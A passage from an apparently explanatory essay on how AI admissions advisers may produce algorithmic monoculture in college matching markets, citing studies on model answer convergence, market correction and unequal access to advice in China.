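*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) studies a market closer to the applicants' side. Participants each choose a shared or private source of advice, then take turns in random order picking from the remaining options. If the advice is more likely to rank any two options correctly than incorrectly, the total value in equilibrium is at least half of what the best combination of advisers would achieve. If the advice can be arbitrarily wrong, there is no such limit on the loss.

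A rule that puts the best school last breaks the condition. The model also assumes that each option is worth the same to everyone. When the number of places equals the number of participants, as in the market of Ana, Ben and Cy, the total value is the same however the mechanism assigns the places. The theorem therefore cannot measure the harm when two people would each prefer the other's school.

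*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how similar the advice would be in practice. The study gave 16 language models and a group of people open questions, such as naming a city. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, two copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. Pairing different models reduced agreement, as did having a model list many answers and pick one at random.

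Families give their advisers different information, so the resulting lists should differ more than answers to one fixed question. Lists can also vary at random. When each simulated applicant in Dai and Liu's experiment wrote its first list again, 52% of the programs changed. This randomness could reduce crowding, but it is a poor substitute for differences that reflect applicants' real tastes.

Markets can sometimes correct early crowding. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market and finds that language models choosing for shippers converge strongly at first. Prices, capacities and ratings then respond, and the market's rules determine whether the convergence lasts. College places have no prices that respond in this way, and a correction the following year doesn't help a student who has already missed out because of crowding.

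### Who gets good advice

Free tools have made some advice much cheaper. An Alibaba manager quoted in *Alibaba presenta asesor gratuito de IA para admisión a la universidad* (2026) said that consultants usually charge more than 5,000 yuan and that fewer than 5% of families hire one. A mother in Yan's report paid 300 yuan for an online service after finding that consultants charged about 6,000. *How AI is changing the way China’s students select a university degree* (He, 2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, describes a ride-hailing driver who could not afford a consultant and used several free chatbots instead. He had known only about universities near home, and the chatbots showed him others across the country, but he still thought a human consultant would be better.

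These accounts show that access to information has widened, but not that poorer students now get better places. Families can get the same advice without being equally able to follow it. In Dai and Liu's simulation, one low-income applicant left out the safe programs its mentor had suggested because they were mostly expensive private colleges.

How much a better adviser helps depends on the mechanism. Better forecasts help a wealthy family under immediate acceptance or when the list is capped. Under DA with a full list, they give the family's delegate no advantage over a free delegate that submits the true ranking. A delegate that asks better questions has an advantage under any of these rules.
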